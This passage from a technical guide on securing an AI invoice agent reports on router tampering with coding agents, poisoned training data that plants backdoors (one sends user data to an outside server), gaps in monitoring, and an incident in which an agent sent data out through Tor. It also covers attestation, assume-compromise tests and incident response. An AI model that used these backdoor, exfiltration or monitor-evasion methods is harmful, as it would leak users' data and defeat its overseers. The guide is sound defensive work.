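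Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the attacks in any native setting tested, including modes with automatic review. Claude Code's plan mode is meant to be read-only, but it enforces this through the prompt, which has no effect on a call inserted after the model has answered. The automatic reviews failed because the review requests went through the same router. The researchers did not test Claude Code's default mode, in which people approve actions.

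The attacks lowered the task success rate by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

Reviewer models that the researchers contacted without going through the router blocked 39% to 64% of the malicious calls. An allowlist of domains and packages blocked 31% to 44%. Both defenses also blocked harmless calls. In three of the four attack versions, about half of the calls one reviewer blocked were harmless.

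Fu and colleagues counted only calls blocked before they ran. They didn't test whether limits on the affected services would have contained the damage. A payment limit applies wherever a bad request comes from, so the 0% result isn't evidence against independent boundaries.

### Backdoors planted through training data

An honest host can also run a model with a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 weren't. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

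An attacker may need no more poisoned pages for a large model than for a small one. However, the trigger only made the tested models produce gibberish. In a related test, further training on clean data weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted a more dangerous backdoor in small open models that they trained as agents. They added poisoned examples to about 4,000 records of customer-service work. With 100 poisoned examples, the trigger made the agent send user data to an outside server in 97% of tasks, whereas 40 had no effect. The agent still did its normal work about as well as one trained on clean data, so ordinary performance tests wouldn't have exposed the backdoor.

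Further training on thousands of clean examples left the attack success rate above 90%. A detector that examined the model's internal activity caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks, which made it useless in practice.

In both studies, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results don't show how often commercial models contain them. A designer can treat a triggered backdoor like any other altered output and rely on the same limits outside the model.

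### Choosing a safeguard

| Choice | Disclosure | Altered output | Loss of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send less data | Reduces what can leak | Little help | No help |
| Keep authorisation and logs outside the provider | No help for data already sent | Limits the resulting actions and records them | No help |
| Run the model locally | Keeps data from outside hosts | Removes the outside host and router, but not a backdoor | Replaces the provider's outages with the company's own |
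| Use an attested router | Hides requests from the router's operator | Stops the operator from altering traffic | No help |
| Keep a second provider ready | Another party may receive the data | Allows a switch once someone notices | Helps if the outages are unrelated |

Sending less data means restricting what the harness can fetch. The invoice agent handles about 67 emails a day. Suppose the company's own code limits it to five documents per email, all from that supplier's file, instead of any of the 40,000. An attacker who controlled the model host for a day could get at most 67 emails and 335 documents from the harness. But the storage period matters as much as the fetch limit, because if the host stores prompts for 30 days, the attacker might also find 2,000 earlier emails and up to 10,000 documents.

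The company can also remove bank details before sending an invoice to the model. The model then returns a supplier number, and the company's code looks up the account in its own records. This hides the bank details from the provider and prevents altered output from redirecting the payment to a new account.

A company needs to keep its own logs of what its agents send to a model host. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) points out that this traffic is permitted and encrypted, so a network monitor can't easily spot sensitive data in it. A company-run harness can record which documents it sends before encrypting them.

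A company that runs its model locally still gets the model from someone else, and Boisvert's results show that a backdoor in a downloaded model can survive the company's own training. Running a router in-house also gives limited protection. Companies can use LiteLLM, the package compromised in March 2026, as their own router, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* describes eleven security advisories for it. One of the flaws let any logged-in user make the router send out its provider keys.

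Evidence on loss of service is thin. Four of the 17 resellers Zhang studied had closed by the time the paper was written, but that is weak evidence about established hosts. A second provider protects only against failures that the two don't share. If two hosts are each down 0.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both will be down at once 0.0025% of the time. But if the agent reaches both through a router that is down 0.2% of the time, it will be without a model at least 0.2% of the time.

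Automatic switching can also send data to a host the company never approved. The company should approve and test the backup in advance, and pause work if no approved host is available, since most invoices can wait a few hours.

### What attestation verifies

Confidential computing runs a program in an enclave, a protected environment that the machine's own operating system can't read or change. Remote attestation lets a customer check which program is running there. Xie's group built a router, called AEGIS, that uses both:

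1. The hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs a statement containing that hash and the key for the enclave's encrypted connection.
3. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.
4. If both checks pass, the software sends the request over a connection that ends inside the enclave.

The operator still handles accounts and billing but can't read or alter the messages. In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four types of router attack they tried and added about six milliseconds per request.

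Like a package's hash, the signed hash doesn't show that the program is safe. For that, someone has to inspect the source code and confirm that building it produces the same hash. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of AEGIS to 851 lines to make this practical. In a small trial, one coding agent found eight of the ten flaws the researchers had planted in it, and another found all ten.

Model attestation has a more serious limit, because it can't show that the model is safe. A host could attest to a hash of the model's weights, which would reveal a substituted model, but nobody can inspect billions of weights the way they can inspect 851 lines of code. A backdoored model would pass the check every time, and so would a model with no backdoor that follows instructions in a hostile email.

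AEGIS also requires the customer to trust the model host, since the host receives the request in readable form. The router's operator can still see message lengths and timing, and can make requests fail. The design depends on the hardware maker, and it doesn't cover attacks that extract secrets from the enclave by measuring the processor's physical behaviour.

Having the model host sign each response would be a simpler way to detect tampering by a router, though the router could still read everything. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu's study found no major provider that offered such signatures.

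### Using a second model as a check

A second model can catch the first one's errors only if the two tend to fail on different cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two models each have an error rate of *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is

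*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

If each model's error rate (*p*) is 8% and the correlation between their errors (*ρ*) is 0.56, both models would err together about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. The second model would miss about 60% of the first one's errors instead of 8%. The study itself reports that the models made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

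Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison of more than 350 models, found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across providers. Hossain's group found that frontier models shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so one used as a reviewer would probably raise many false alarms.

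These studies measured judgements and exam answers, not attack detection, so the 60% is not a miss rate for fraud. How often two models fail together also depends on what causes the failure. An attacker's control of one host should not make a model at another host more likely to approve the altered output. A hostile invoice could fool both models, because both read it and attacks written for one model often work on others. Poisoned web pages could also have entered both models' training data.

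A second model at an outside host also has to read the invoice, so another company could leak it. For payments, it is better to have ordinary code compare the request with the purchase order, because this doesn't send the data to anyone else.

### Who controls credentials, enforcement and evidence

OpenAI distinguishes agents that a company runs on its own infrastructure from agents that run on a provider's platform. The table builds on that distinction by showing what a breach at the provider could expose in each case.

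| | Company-run agent | Provider-run agent |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The company holds and issues them | The platform may store or issue them, and the company decides what access to grant |
| Enforcement | The company controls the sandbox, the tool gateway and its own services | The platform isolates customers from one another, and the company can still set limits at its own services |
| Evidence | The company logs requests and tool calls but can't see inside the model host | The company depends on the platform's logs, plus records from its own services |
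| Exposed by a breach at the provider | Data sent to the model | That data, plus stored files, memory and access tokens |

A company gains more control by running its own agent, but only if it has the staff to do it well. A small firm may isolate its agent less securely than a good platform would. It can let the platform run the harness but keep the gateway to its payment service in-house. OpenAI notes that the customer remains responsible for such a gateway even when a remote agent sends the request.

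A company that uses any hosted model still has to trust the host with the data it sends. A contract can set how long the host keeps prompts, whether it may train on them and how quickly it must report a breach. But the company usually can't verify that the host keeps these promises, and compensation doesn't make leaked data private again. Relying on a contract is reasonable for routine invoices, whose disclosure would be embarrassing but bearable. If leaking a document would do more harm than any contract could repair, the company should process it with a local model or without the agent.

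## Testing the design and responding to a compromise

A company cannot verify many of its provider's promises, but it can test the boundaries it sets for its own agents. If an agent causes no harm during a test, either the attack did not change the model's behavior or a boundary blocked the harmful action, and the company needs to know which. It should therefore attack the working agent, and separately send harmful calls directly to the boundaries as if an attacker already controlled the model.

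The hypothetical invoice agent can serve as the example for both tests. The company has redesigned it with these limits:

- The document store gives the agent at most 50 documents per task.
- The payment service pays only suppliers on file, using the bank details on file, up to $2,000 per payment and $10,000 in any 24 hours.
- Each access token works at one service and expires after ten minutes.

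The agent can't change the supplier file or the limits. A clerk still reads the bank statement every 30 days.

### Attacking the working agent

In the first test, attackers write the emails and PDF attachments that the agent reads, and revise them after each failure. They know the agent's rules, as in the protocol that Narisetty and colleagues propose. The company measures:

- attack success: the share of scenarios in which an unauthorised effect occurs within a stated number of attempts
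- task completion: the share of legitimate tasks the agent finishes, compared with the same agent without safeguards
- false blocks: the share of legitimate actions that the safeguards refuse

The first figure means little without the other two.

Tests need an exact definition of a successful attack. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs. They found similar rates of complete attacks (5.6% and 5.3%), but one found partial compliance in 2.0% of runs and the other in 7.3%. Counting effects is simpler. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts an attack as successful if it causes any unauthorised side effect. For the invoice agent, the records of the payment, mail and document services would usually show whether an attack had succeeded.

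A score of zero may also mean that the test couldn't have detected a failure. In Narisetty's test of Progent, attacks on office tasks never succeeded, even with no defence. The researchers checked a typical run and found that the hostile text had reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. The agent could carry out three of the six attack goals when asked directly. The attacks had therefore really failed, but the test didn't measure whether Progent could stop them. A company should run the same attacks with the safeguards off, and confirm that the hostile text reaches the model and that the agent can do the harmful thing.

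Tests also need to include different attack techniques. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. The model withstood the attacker in only 36% of scenarios when the attacker was limited to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation. The general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique. NIST, the US standards institute, advises testers to repeat attempts and to report results for each task as well as overall, since an average can hide one task that is easy to attack.

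### Replacing the model's output

*Parallax* (2026) shows why attacking the working agent isn't enough. Its developers first tested their safety layer with three live models. All three refused every harmful request, with the layer on or off, so the runs gave no information about the layer. The developers then removed the model and sent 280 harmful and 50 legitimate tool calls directly to the checks. They call this an assume-compromise evaluation.

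With default settings, the checks blocked 277 of the 280 harmful calls and none of the 50 legitimate ones. One of the three harmful calls that got through was `env`, a command that lists a program's environment variables, which often include keys. The strictest settings blocked all 280 harmful calls but also 18 legitimate ones.

The developers had used early runs to find missing rules, such as one for credential files, and added them before reporting the results. The 277 figure therefore covers attacks they had already seen. Calls written by someone who hadn't seen the rules would be a fairer test.

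*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) applied the method to payments. The test used a fixed "model output" containing a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain, a framework for building agents, ran the call by default. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, blocked it because the attacker's account wasn't on a list of approved accounts, which the model couldn't influence.

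A suite of 48 altered calls then exposed a flaw in an early version of ScopeGate. One call gave the amount as NaN ("not a number"). A rule that refuses any amount greater than the limit lets NaN through, because comparing NaN with the limit returns false. The repaired rule accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit. After the repair, ScopeGate blocked all 48 calls, as well as 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal.

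For the invoice agent, the test calls might include:

- a payment of $2,000.01, and a sixth payment of $2,000 within 24 hours
- two payments sent at the same instant when only one fits under the daily cap
- an amount that is negative, written as text or NaN
- a supplier whose name differs from a real one by a single look-alike letter
- a request for a 51st document
- a request to raise a limit or add a supplier

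The test should include harmful sequences of calls in which each call looks acceptable on its own. *Parallax*, for instance, checks the command that runs a script but not the script's contents, so a compromised agent could write a malicious script in one step and run it in the next.

### Testing the other failures

The same approach works for a changed tool, a stolen token and a false provider response. These tests need a copy of the system with invented documents and no real money.

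| Failure | What the tester does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Changed tool | Alters the PDF converter's description, adds a "send" action, then separately has the unaltered tool return false bank details | The harness blocks the changed tool until someone reviews it, and the payment service ignores the bank details |
| Stolen token | Copies a live payment token to another machine and uses it at once, after cancellation and after ten minutes | The payment limits hold, and the token stops working on time (if it is tied to a key, the copy never works) |
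| False provider response | Puts a stand-in server where the harness expects the model, and has it return harmful calls | The payment and document limits hold |

The stand-in server should also answer any requests the harness sends to a reviewer model at the same provider. Otherwise, the test would miss the kind of failure seen in Fu's router study, where automatic reviews failed because they passed through the compromised router.

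KloudStax's Vinay Thakker told Help Net Security that known attack paths should run as automated tests whenever someone adds a tool or connector, because these additions change the exposure. Human testers can then look for paths that nobody has written a test for.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose 300 independent attacks on the invoice agent all fail. The true success rate could still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could be without making 300 failures in a row surprising. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

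*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

An approximation is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. The payment agent discussed earlier needed a failure rate of about one in a million. Supporting that rate would take about three million trials without a failure.

Published bounds can differ slightly from this formula. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, found no unsafe actions in 240 attack scenarios. It gives an upper bound of 1.58%, while the formula gives 3/240, or 1.25%, because the benchmark uses a stricter, two-sided interval.

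The bound covers only attacks like those tested. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that two standard attack templates never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, in 144 trials each, which gives an upper bound of 2.6% on each template's success rate. A third template exceeded that bound, succeeding in 3.4% of trials. The bound also does not cover attackers who adapt. NIST reports that in the Gray Swan competition described earlier, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts and successfully attacked each of the 13 models at least once.

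The trials also have to be independent. If a company runs ten attacks 30 times each, and each attack always gives the same result, it has ten observations instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26%. *Cortex* (2026) counts an adaptive attack that takes several attempts as one trial with a fixed budget, because each attempt builds on the last.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to Mellafe Zuvic's 48 calls, because the checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, and the calls were chosen by hand rather than drawn at random from everything an attacker might send. A clean result shows only that those 48 calls fail, so a tester who wants to learn more has to try different calls rather than repeat these.

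Measured false-block rates have a margin of error too. *Parallax* reports no false blocks in 50 legitimate calls, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. If each of the invoice agent's 67 daily emails led to one legitimate action, a 6% rate would block about four of those actions a day.

Finally, a test can record zero successful attacks because the testers checked the wrong places. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. For example, a tester who watches only outgoing email would miss a contract's terms hidden in a payment reference.

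### The invoice agent after safeguards

Before the redesign, any single failure could cost the company $500,000, and nearly every one could expose all 40,000 documents. The table shows the new maximums, assuming that attacks can continue until the clerk reads the next bank statement.

| Failure | Money in 24 hours | Money before the clerk's check | Documents exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile emails | $10,000 | $300,000 | 50 per email, or all 40,000 after 800 emails |
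| Model mistakes | $10,000 | $300,000 | Up to 50 per misaddressed reply |
| Compromised PDF converter | $10,000 | $300,000 | About 3,300 a day, or all 40,000 in 12 days |
| Stolen payment token | $10,000 | $10,000 | None |
| Stolen document token | None | None | 50 |
| Compromised model provider | $10,000 | $300,000 | About 3,300 a day, or all 40,000 in 12 days |
| Compromised payment service | $500,000 | $500,000 | None |

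In every row but the last, the money can go only to suppliers on file, who may return it. A stranger gains nothing from a payment unless they control a supplier's account or persuade an employee to change the bank details on file. Anyone who can edit the supplier file is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

The two combined failures from the original table would also do less damage now. A thief who gets a token through a hostile email can use it for at most ten minutes after the company switches the agent off, instead of 90 days. A theft the clerk misses now costs $10,000 instead of $1.5 million. That figure assumes the cap applies to any 24-hour period. If the cap reset at midnight, a thief could make five payments just before and five just after, taking $20,000.

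Two of the limits are weaker than they look. The $10,000 daily cap allows $300,000 of wrong payments between the clerk's monthly checks, so checking daily would reduce the possible loss more than halving the cap. The document limit applies to each task, but every email starts a new task. A daily limit, or a rule that the agent may open only the sender's own file, would prevent the slow loss of the whole archive.

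The safeguards also stop some legitimate work. Northgate's $4,950 invoice is now above the limit, so a person has to pay it.

If an attacker compromises the payment service, its limits no longer apply and the possible loss returns to $500,000, which the attacker could send to anyone. Better tokens or stricter rules at the same service won't help, but keeping less money in the account will, as long as a separate bank holds it. The agent can spend at most $300,000 in 30 days, so the other $200,000 only adds to the possible loss. If the clerk checked the statement each week and then topped the account up to $70,000, the agent could still pay everything its limits allow. The most that could be lost before the next check, through a compromised payment service or any other failure in the table, would fall to $70,000.

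### Records that connect a payment to its cause

To investigate a bad payment, responders have to trace it back to the text that may have caused it. An invented record for the invoice agent might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| User | The clerk who assigned the work |
| Agent | The invoice agent, with its software and model versions |
| Task | Task 7714 |
| Input sources | The IDs of one email, its PDF and three stored contracts |
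| Decision | Payment service: allowed, supplier on file, under both limits |
| Action | Pay Northgate $1,850 |
| Effect | Paid at 10:04, with the bank's reference number |

The records of an agent's action come from different systems, so each system has to record the same task number. OpenAI notes that an access gateway can show what the agent attempted and under what authority, while the harness can help explain why. The record of the effect should come from the service that carried out the action, so that responders can tell a blocked attempt from a completed one without relying on the agent's own report.

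Input sources are easy to leave out of an agent's log, but it is hard to investigate a compromise without them. Anthropic warns that once a poisoned tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. If the log also lists what the agent had read, responders who find one hostile email can look up every action the agent took after reading it. They can see which text was in the model's context, but not which text influenced it.

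An attacker who controls an agent has a reason to edit its log. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping the log where the model can't reach it, in storage that allows new entries but no changes. *Parallax* adds a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the links after it. But whoever controls the program that writes the log can rebuild the chain or record false entries from the start. Copying the latest hash to another system each hour would reveal a rebuilt chain, though not an entry that was false when written.

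*Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends that logs include complete prompts, whereas OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content. Logging full prompts would copy the company's contracts, and any password that reached the context, into another place where an attacker could steal them. But without the prompts, responders may be unable to find the hostile instruction. A reasonable middle ground is to keep document IDs and decisions in the main log, and the full text in a separate store that few people can open and that deletes it after a set time.

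Logs can also carry an attack to whoever reads them. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text. An agent that helps investigate an incident should therefore treat the log as untrusted and be unable to send data or change anything.

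### What monitoring can't see

Companies often run endpoint monitoring on employees' computers to look for suspicious programs and file changes. It can't detect activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, which appears as a single process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs from Cowork afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Monitoring is safer outside the virtual machine, at the points where the agent's work leaves it, such as the network proxy, the credential broker and the payment service. Monitoring there shows effects and destinations, but not what happened inside the machine. A monitoring program inside would see more, but an agent that took control of the machine could switch it off.

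NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a second-hand account from a security vendor, describes a July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Network monitoring detected data leaving one of the institute's test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic goes. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and contained the incident in about an hour, then reviewed more than 212,000 messages from 122 test runs.

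### Working through a response

Many attacks are harder to notice. Suppose a hostile email on Friday makes the invoice agent save a note in its memory to copy all replies to suppliers to an "archive" address that belongs to the attacker. For six days the agent does its normal work while also sending the attacker copies of documents. On Thursday at 10:00, Northgate calls to ask why a stranger has its contract.

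At 10:05 the company stops the agent's tasks and freezes its queue. It pauses the agent's machine instead of deleting it, because its memory and files are evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's *SoK* also recommends blocking outgoing traffic and preserving the conversation history and logs.

Stopping the agent doesn't cancel its authority. If the authorisation server issued a payment token at 10:04, anyone with a usable copy can spend money with it until 10:14. If the company only revokes the token, the agent keeps running with the documents it has already read and can ask for a new token, and the payment service may complete payments it has already accepted. OpenAI therefore treats stopping and revoking as separate operations and says response controls have to cover both. The company should first block new tokens for this agent, then cancel the existing ones. If the agent has its own identity,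 separate from the clerk's, the clerk can go on working.

Next, the company checks other systems for anything the agent has left behind, including scheduled payments, unsent emails, sub-agents and tokens that the broker obtained by exchange. Someone should try a cancelled token at each service to confirm that the service rejects it.

The logs then show what the attacker received. If 40 replies went to the false address, the document limit means at most 2,000 documents leaked, and the document store's log shows which ones. The company can't get them back, but it can warn the suppliers and change any passwords the documents contained. If the agent also altered invoice records, the company restores them from a copy made before Friday's email and checks them against the bank's records.

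Restarting the agent now would resume the leak, because the note is still in its memory. Thakker says recovery means cleaning everything the agent could write to, including shared settings and reply templates. This is much easier if the company has recorded hashes of the approved prompts, skills, tool descriptions and policies, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends, because any file that no longer matches needs checking. Memory changes during normal work, so a hash can't show which changes are hostile. The company can restore a memory snapshot from before Friday, or start with an empty memory if nobody knows when the attack began.

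Some of this work could be automated. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), unrelated to the security firm of that name, describes a system that detects an incident, guides the agent to contain it and recover using the agent's own tools, and writes rules to block similar incidents. This suits unintentional mistakes, but a hijacked agent may not cooperate in its own containment. OpenAI would restrict automatic responses to narrow actions approved in advance and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people.

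Before restarting the agent, the company adds the incident to both tests. It adds Friday's email, with several variations, to the attacks on the working agent, and a reply with an unapproved extra recipient to the calls sent directly to the boundaries. That call will succeed until the company adds a mail gateway that accepts only addresses on the supplier file. The agent should stay off until the gateway blocks the call.

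A team can practise all this before a real incident. Thakker suggests revealing one clue at a time, such as a customer complaint, then an odd pattern in the logs, then the hostile message itself. At each stage, the team has to say whether it can tie the activity to one agent, whether it can stop that agent without halting everyone's work, and who decides. He advises against rehearsing only obvious incidents. In the most expensive incident he saw this year, agents on one engineer's account spent about $500,000 on cloud services in 36 hours, which was eventually discovered through the bill.
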